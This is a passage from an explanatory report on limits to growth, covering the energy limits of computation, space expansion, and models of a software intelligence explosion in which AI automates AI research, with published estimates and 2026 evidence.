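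Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz used "substitution" for several processes, including switching from oil to solar power, buying goods that need fewer resources, and inventing machines that burn less fuel, but their equations contain no separate variable for any of these. The critics had no general way to turn a physical limit into a limit on economic value.

Georgescu-Roegen was right on the narrower physical question, because any service that needs some minimum amount of energy has a maximum output per joule. But he did not show that the maximum was close, and if it is a million times the current level, it matters little over Stiglitz's 50 to 60 years. The energy supply is also less restrictive than a stock of oil. Sunlight will continue for billions of years whether or not anyone uses it, so it limits output per year much more tightly than total output.

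### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether resources were becoming scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 bundle rose over ten years, Simon would pay the increase, and if it fell, Ehrlich's side would pay the decrease. World population grew by about 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

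The result counts against the prediction that population growth must soon make metals scarcer, but it is weak evidence about longer periods. Metal prices were high in 1980, and when the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski replayed the bet over ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Prices also depend on recessions, new mines and the cost of fuel for digging. And using a metal rarely destroys it, so the bet did not cover resources like oil that are used up.

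No bet of this kind could reveal a distant limit. Georgescu-Roegen compared relying on such evidence to watching one person until age 30 and concluding that their arteries will never harden. Physics is a better guide for tasks whose minimum energy is known, such as computation.

### The minimum energy of a computation

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses this example to explain how ordinary chips discard information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

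Real chips cannot get close to this number. Electrical noise would constantly flip a switch that used so little energy, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips of the present type could become at calculations with 4-bit numbers, the shortest that developers commonly use for AI. It assumes that each operation flips at least 30 transistors and perhaps as many as 3,000.

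Wires may waste more energy than transistors. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit calculation. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Engineers can lower the voltage, but below about 0.2 volts transistors leak so much current that the savings tend to disappear.

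Ho and colleagues combine these factors to estimate a ceiling of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, though this could easily be five times too high or too low. The estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote.

Hardware has improved since. NVIDIA specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre with its 2026 Rubin chips can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit training operations per second at peak, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. The ceiling is about 340 times higher, a gap of a little over eight doublings. Because the ceiling is uncertain, the gap could be roughly six to eleven doublings. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace reaching the central estimate of the ceiling would take around 23 years.

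Much of the recent gain in energy efficiency comes from using shorter numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the Rubin data centre performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, close to the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². This comparison slightly understates Rubin's advantage, because its figure covers the whole site and the H100's covers only the chip. Going from 16 bits to 4 gives nearly nine times as many operations for the same energy. Developers cannot repeat this saving many times, since a number needs at least one bit.

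The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 sold for around $30,000 in 2023 and would use only about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour could power at most 1.7 × 10²³ operations at the estimated ceiling. Lowering the price further would require cheaper energy or a different kind of computer.

### Other kinds of computer

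A different technology might come closer to Landauer's limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note by Forethought (2025), assumes that one 8-bit operation must erase about 10 bits. This gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about four million times what a Rubin data centre achieves with 8-bit numbers, or 22 doublings. The estimate leaves out the extra energy that reliable switches need. Allowing 10 to 100 times as much energy for reliability leaves 15 to 19 doublings.

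Reversible computers could in principle go further. They never discard information, so their inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, and their circuits recover most of the energy they use instead of turning it into heat. But the circuits must change state gradually to do this, so saving energy means computing more slowly or building more chips. Engineers have not shown that a reversible computer could compete with ordinary ones.

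Landauer's limit concerns energy lost as heat. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much more distant limit on speed. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/(πħ) basic operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to energy by E = mc², the maximum is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, some 110 doublings beyond one Rubin chip. But Lloyd's computer would be a ball of radiation at about a billion degrees, and nobody knows how to contain or program one. His calculation proves that a limit exists but gives no useful estimate of where technology will stop.

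### Heat and sunlight

Every computer must get rid of the heat it produces. Doubling a computer's length, width and height gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface through which heat can escape. Engineers therefore pump liquid through dense machines. In space, where there is no surrounding air or water, heat can leave only as radiation. A surface at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about one square kilometre of panels that radiate from both sides.

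Heat also limits how much power people can use on Earth, even if fusion made energy nearly free. People now use about 20 terawatts. At 60 times that level, the waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2°C. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much power, or 18 doublings. Data centres have grown since then, so a little of this increase has already happened. Capturing the Sun's whole output from space would add another 30 doublings.

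| Source of additional computation | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips, up to the ceiling of Ho and colleagues | 340-fold | 8 |
| Any irreversible chip, up to Forethought's Landauer figure | 4 million-fold | 22 |
| More power from sunlight on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |
| The Sun's entire output | a further billionfold | 30 |

The two rows for chips overlap, so the total is about 56 doublings with conventional chips and 70 with the best irreversible ones. The estimates for chips are firmer than those for energy. Covering much of the Earth in solar panels would conflict with farming, forests and almost all other uses of land, so a political limit would probably take effect long before the physical one.

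### Why expansion into space is too slow

People or machines could settle other solar systems once they had used all the Sun's energy. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After t years of expansion at light speed, its annual growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe how a lack of space would slow the growth of machines that copy themselves. On a flat surface, hexagonal machines that build copies beside themselves can double for only about five generations. After that, machines in the middle are surrounded and only those at the edge have room to copy themselves, so the population grows with the square of time.

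A population spreading through space at a limited speed can eventually grow only with the cube of time. Freitas and Merkle give the example of interstellar probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and whose population grows by a factor of 2.7 every 500 years. Exponential growth at that rate requires the radius of the occupied region to grow by one part in 1,500 each year. At a radius of 150 light-years, that is a tenth of a light-year per year, which is as fast as the probes can travel, so beyond that point faster copying no longer speeds up growth.

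Cubic growth follows the growth law with p = 2/3. It never stops, but each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. If human energy use grew 1% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. After about 5,200 years, it would exceed the combined output of all the stars that a light-speed expansion could have reached by then, even if they were all as bright as the Sun and as closely packed as the stars near us.

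Distance also limits how well a large computer can work as one machine. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, and it takes over eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun. A computer the size of the solar system would therefore behave more like many separate minds than a single fast one.

### More computation is not the same as more intelligence

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives limits on how fast AI can improve from a site's power, cooling and memory bandwidth. Such limits can rule out infinite ability at a finite date, but ability could still rise enormously before growth slows. A limit on computation also does not determine how much intelligence each operation can provide.

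The human brain suggests that today's AI software is far from the best possible. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, though this could be wrong by several factors of ten. A Rubin data centre running at its peak 8-bit speed could perform that many in under half an hour, using about $4,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the estimate is even roughly right, people already have the hardware to train a human-level mind cheaply but don't know how to do it.

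However, large increases in computation can bring much smaller gains in ability. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that if past trends continue, a millionfold improvement in chips would bring only about two jumps the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Whether that is a lot depends on what the jumps let a system do, and counting operations does not measure this.

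Search problems show how little computation can achieve by itself. Suppose a computer tests recipes made up of yes-or-no choices, at one operation per recipe. In one year, a 100-megawatt Rubin data centre could test every recipe with up to 94 choices. At Forethought's Landauer figure, a computer that used all the Sun's output for the next five billion years could test every recipe with up to about 210 choices, but only a tiny fraction of those with 300.

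A single insight can do better than all that energy. If someone proves that the first 100 choices don't affect the result, the computer can ignore them, which shrinks the search by a factor of 10³⁰. But not every problem has such a shortcut. Some useful knowledge also depends on facts that reasoning alone can't supply, such as how a new drug affects the liver. Finding those facts takes laboratories and patients as well as computers.

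## The software loop on fixed hardware: when research by AI speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and nobody adds any chips. A discovery about AI software can then increase the number of researchers, which discoveries in Jones's model do not do. If a discovery halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the chips that ran 1,000 of them can now run 2,000.

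### The condition for acceleration

Let C be the amount of computing power and A the efficiency of the software, meaning how many AI researchers one unit of computing power can run. The research workforce is then

L = CA

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Substituting CA for L gives

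dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

While C is fixed, δC^λ is constant, so this is the growth law with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β. If ideas get harder to find, β is positive, and we can divide by it to write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p was 1 − β. Letting AI do the research adds λ to p. If λ is 1 and software has the same β as the US economy, about 3, then p is −1 and each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. If software instead has the β of chip density, 0.2, then p is 1.8 and each doubling takes 57% as long. More chips would speed up growth in both cases without changing p.

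Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this loop without calculus. In its example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. How quickly the software improves after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months taken | r |
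|---|---|---|
| 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2, then 2, then 2 | 1 |
| 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. But in the last row the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the total time never exceeds eight months, no matter how many doublings there are.

A loop with r below 1 slows down but can still produce large gains. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would make software 32 times as efficient in ten months. Forethought compares this gain to the current yearly improvement from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

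### More copies or better ones

In this model, efficiency gains let the chips run more and more copies of a researcher, but no copy becomes cleverer. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

Companies can also use better software to train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, get the same equation for this case by assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call the assumption potentially questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in ability are worth more than this assumption implies. But Ho and Whitfill think intelligence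 has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case a model with intelligence as its output would have a lower return to research. Forethought avoids the problem by counting any gain in ability as a doubling if it adds as much cognitive output as doubling the number of copies would, though nobody knows how to measure ability in those units.

The number of copies could be large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computation than today's systems.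 Forethought notes that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

A large workforce at the start gives research a one-off boost, whereas r determines whether it keeps accelerating afterwards.

### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so the estimates of r come from research by people. The best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength into savings in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on new versions. It found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15,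 so the true value could be slightly above 1. Because the paper measured effort in computer tests rather than people, the result may reflect the value of experiments more than the value of extra researchers.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
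| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and these programs have little in common with language models. The ranges also assume that the equation is correct, and a single rate of improvement per field is not enough to test that.

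A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% / 23% = 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The shortcut is accurate only after both rates have been steady for long enough, but two smooth exponential curves can then be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately. The US productivity figures that Bloom and colleagues used are so smooth that Erdil and colleagues count their 67 years as worth about three independent observations. These data do not rule out that extra researchers had no effect. Estimating r from such curves assumes that research effort caused the progress.

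Ho and Whitfill applied the same methods to AI with newer data. They used published papers as the measure of effort and found central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models had the highest estimate and the only range entirely above 1, at 1.1 to 3.2. The other two ranges start at 0.4 and 0.7.

Counting papers about language is a doubtful way to measure the research effort behind language models, because it misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its computing power 3.7-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, so r is about 0.96. But OpenAI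 also learned from universities, whose staff and computing power grew more slowly. Including them would raise r, possibly above 1.

Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding the chips fixed would cut each of their estimates to a third of its value, well below 1, if experiments account for two thirds of research effort. How far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers from two versions of its model.

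Forethought starts from similar data and adjusts it by judgement. It allows up to a doubling of r for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought halves to 0.5 to 2 because the chips are fixed. The adjustments are as large as the differences between the estimates, so the final range reflects Forethought's judgement at least as much as the data.

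Chan and colleagues add two reasons to doubt the estimates of r for AI. First, the estimates measure how efficiently companies train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently they run one, and the returns may differ. Second, AI companies were buying chips rapidly throughout the period, and some of the best improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly in large training runs. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to chips, which would make the estimates of r too high for a loop without new chips.

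Together, these estimates put r for AI software on fixed hardware somewhere near 1, with no good evidence about whether it is above or below 1. They make a value as low as the US economy's 0.3 look unlikely for software research in general, although correcting for experiments could bring r back down to about that level.

### A tenfold faster pace in 18 months

Chan and colleagues project what would happen after full automation if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else held research back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

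They present this as an illustration, and it is very sensitive to λ. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic, but hope the ratio λ/β is still about right. Even if it is, the speed of acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
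|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |

If researchers duplicate much of one another's work, as in the last row, the same return to research takes more than twice as long to produce the same acceleration. Software also has to become 15 million times as efficient, compared with a few hundred times in the first row. The smaller gain is modest if AI still learns much less efficiently than people do, but software might well reach its limit before achieving the larger one.

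In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that the first fully automated research makes progress 2 to 32 times as fast, that software can then improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching a ceiling, and that there is a 60% chance of further acceleration. Drawing values at random from these ranges, they find about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. The ranges are their own guesses, so these percentages summarise their opinion and do not test it. Part of the 60% result also comes from the initial boost alone, since a steady threefold speed-up is enough to fit three years of progress into one.

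### The 15% threshold

The projections above assume that AI has already taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scored about 159, so the best models were gaining roughly 15 points a year.

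Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity with a shortcut, dividing one growth rate by another. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They estimate the third from how scores rise with the computing power used in training. Multiplying that power by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more computing power. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

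Gaining one point on the index requires software that is about 15% more efficient, which at a return of 1 takes about 15% more research. The loop sustains itself if the extra point then makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

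To estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

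Cunningham and colleagues regard 9% as an upper estimate because they think the engineers very probably overstated their gains, and because engineering is only part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it is not quite comparable with the 16 points.

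The 15% is as uncertain as the 9%. Companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, so estimates of how fast research effort grows are largely guesses. The threshold also depends on the growth of software efficiency, which is uncertain too. The table applies the formula to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

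| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training run, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (main training run, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all software, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. Other corrections raise the threshold. For Stockfish, the shortcut of dividing growth rates overstated the return almost threefold. An error of that size here would put the threshold above 40%. Research effort has also probably grown faster than threefold in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

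Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the middle quantity. In a company that spends its money well, the value of a better AI researcher is limited by the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers. They multiply that share by a number for how much one index point is worth compared with more copies. Based on a 2023 study, they put this number between 0.15 and 0.3. For the product to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. No company has published what share of its research budget it spends this way.

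The calculation supports their conclusion that the loop was probably not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but the margin is too small to be confident. The calculation also gives only an average. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so if the average was near 9%, the latest points are probably worth more than that.

### Growth spurts

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee that acceleration continues. AI is likely to help more with some parts of model training than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary spurts.

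Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the computing power needed for the run to 55% of the original, so training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient makes training 1.98 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that process can bring the figure to 2. Growth in overall efficiency therefore stalls even if AI keeps improving that process at the same rate. A component that can be improved only slightly, such as a kernel whose efficiency can at most double, stalls growth in the same way.

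The same arithmetic applies to the research itself. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, but people must still do the other 10% at their old speed, research becomes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. As research approaches this limit, better software adds almost nothing to the effective workforce, and p falls from 1 + λ − β towards 1 − β, its value with a fixed number of researchers.

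There are still such tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. But the list keeps getting shorter. If AI took over half of the remaining human work each year, the limit on research speed would double each year, from ten times the old speed to 20 and then 40. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automation could overcome such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough through research on both software and hardware. They also say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much these will slow the rest.

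An experiment by METR shows what the end of a spurt might look like. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train in the fastest time. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made hardly any further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the apples within reach. The experiment used one generation of agents on one heavily optimised program, and better agents may find improvements that these could not. For the loop to continue, each round of improvements would have to make the agents capable enough to find the next.

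Acceleration could also stay limited to AI software. The loop needs only the abilities that improve that software, such as optimising code and testing changes, and these are easy to practise because a computer can check the results. Software efficiency might therefore improve faster and faster for some time while AI's ability to treat patients or run a business improves at its usual pace.

### Evidence from 2026

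Several measures of AI progress sped up in 2026. In L = CA, the AI workforce (L) can grow because software becomes more efficient (A) or because companies devote more chips to it (C). Only the growth from more efficient software is the software loop. Progress can also speed up because companies train models with more computing power and data.

An earlier acceleration shows how hard these causes are to separate. Progress on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* sped up around the time companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over the same few months, companies also increased the computing power that models use to answer and the amount of reinforcement learning in their training. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a test that allows models only five attempts and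 no outside tools. Better methods clearly mattered, but this pattern could have arisen without AI inventing them.

Anthropic has published more direct evidence of AI doing research. It estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that the share of its research and development work Claude did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This establishes that better models do more research, which is half of the loop, but not that the research improves the next models enough to keep the loop going.

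As a rough estimate, if people at Anthropic did as much work in August as in March, and Claude's share came on top of that, the total amount of research rose by about a third. At the previous year's pace, the best models gained around six index points in those five months, so each point added about 5% more research, which is below the 15% threshold. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, if Claude's share consists of the less valuable tasks. Some of the increase must also have come from running Claude on more chips, which is merely more input.

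OpenAI's figures concern the other half of the loop. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published in November 2026, tracks its models' pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main training run. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR would have expected a slowdown, because under the standard scaling laws each further doubling of computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before.

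Steady growth in computing power therefore cannot explain the record. A sudden increase in computing power could explain part of it, as could training data that more closely resembled OpenAI's code. The remaining explanation is better algorithms, and the timing gives some reason to think that people rather than AI found them, at least at first. The faster decline began in early 2026, when Claude led only about 1% of the work at Anthropic, and a new training method takes months to reach a finished model. OpenAI's researchers may have relied on AI more than Anthropic's did, but OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

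A sevenfold speed-up also doesn't establish that p is above 1, because one very good idea can lower the loss quickly for a year and then produce no further gains. To distinguish the two cases, OpenAI could train models with its 2025 and 2026 methods on the same data and with the same computing power, which would isolate the gain from algorithms. It would also need to record which of the new methods its AI systems had found. If the systems' share of those discoveries kept rising, and the gains kept arriving faster without more chips for research, the software loop would be operating.

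## Time per cycle as a limit

A better training method speeds up AI research only after someone has trained a model with it, which can take months. The growth law leaves out this wait and treats every gain in ability as immediately available to research. The generation time is the time one turn of the loop takes. Ord argues that whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date depends on how the generation time changes.

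### Gains that arrive in steps

If p = 2 and k = 1 in the growth law and A starts at 1, the continuous equation is dA/dt = A², and A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If gains instead arrive only at the end of each year, and each gain equals the square of A at the start of that year, then A is 1 + 1² = 2 after one year. In the following years it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite in every year because a finite number plus its square is finite.

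Ord compares the difference between growth in steps and continuous growth to compound interest. At 100% annual interest, $1 grows to $2 after a year if the bank adds interest once, and to $2.72 if it adds interest continuously. When growth feeds on itself more strongly, the same change can raise the result from 2 to infinity.

With a fixed generation time, then, no feedback is strong enough to produce infinity at a finite date. Ord's theorem covers generation times that change:

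A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds its starting level plus that total, however many cycles there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then.

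Huge gains cannot make up for cycles that are too slow. But if the cycles shorten fast enough, adding 1 to A each time is enough.

### A worked example

If the first cycle lasts 12 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the total time is 12 + 10.8 + 9.72 + … = 12/0.1 = 120 months, so infinitely many cycles would fit into ten years.

If no cycle can take less than 3 months, cycles stop getting shorter after about 13 cycles, or 90 months. If each cycle doubles A, growth from then on is exponential, at 16-fold a year. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the nth cycle takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on).

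| Cycles completed by | 10% shorter each time | 10% shorter, minimum 3 months | 12/n months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 36 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Month 60 | 6 | 6 | 82 |
| Month 90 | 13 | 13 | about 1,000 |
| Month 114 | 28 | 21 | about 7,500 |
| Month 120 | infinitely many | 23 | about 12,000 |
| Month 180 | – | 43 | about 1.8 million |

The last column is far ahead for most of the ten years but never reaches infinity. Its cycles shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. If each cycle doubles A, then A grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity requires an unusual equation, such as dA/dt = A log A. Ord considers such growth the default once cycles take time.

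### Solomonoff and Moravec

The AI researcher Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a loop that shortens its own cycles. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper computers would then buy more artificial scientists. His equations are

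dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

where c is the size of the whole research community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is spending and a sets the pace. Both c and x start at 1. If each year's spending could buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. Ten times the spending cuts this to under five years, and a tenth of it lengthens it to about 21. Solomonoff expected hardware to be cheap enough for the process to begin around 2025, provided the software existed.

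He did not expect a literal infinity, and he noted that the fall in costs had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. But he thought 100-fold growth was very likely.

In Ord's simpler version of the model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Each generation of chips would have to reach the market in half the time of the last, and Ord doubts that factories could keep up.

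In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how weak the feedback between knowledge and computer speed could be and still drive both to infinity in a finite time. He assumed that knowledge grows at a rate set by computer speed. If speed is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If speed grows as the square of knowledge, both reach infinity at a finite date.

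Growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity in a finite time. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that if x starts at 1 and dx/dt = x^1.01, x becomes infinite at t = 100. With dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x stays finite at every finite time, but with dx/dt = x(1 + log x)^2, it becomes infinite at t = 1.

Whether infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time also depends on how quickly the cycles shorten. If the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, its cycle takes 12/n months, as in the table's last column, and the total time grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, infinitely many cycles fit into about 20 months.

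### How short AI research cycles could become

Ord's examples of AI feedback loops take from seconds to decades per cycle. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that supplies it with prompts and tools, in seconds. A better method for the main training run takes months to develop. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. Rewriting the scaffold, for example, leaves the model unchanged. Ord therefore expects these loops to stall quickly.

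Training a new model is probably the most important delay in the software loop. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more, and Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. That growth cannot continue for long, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The longest training run* that runs of more than 14 to 15 months would produce worse models than runs started later. Epoch AI has since lowered the estimate to about nine months and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027.

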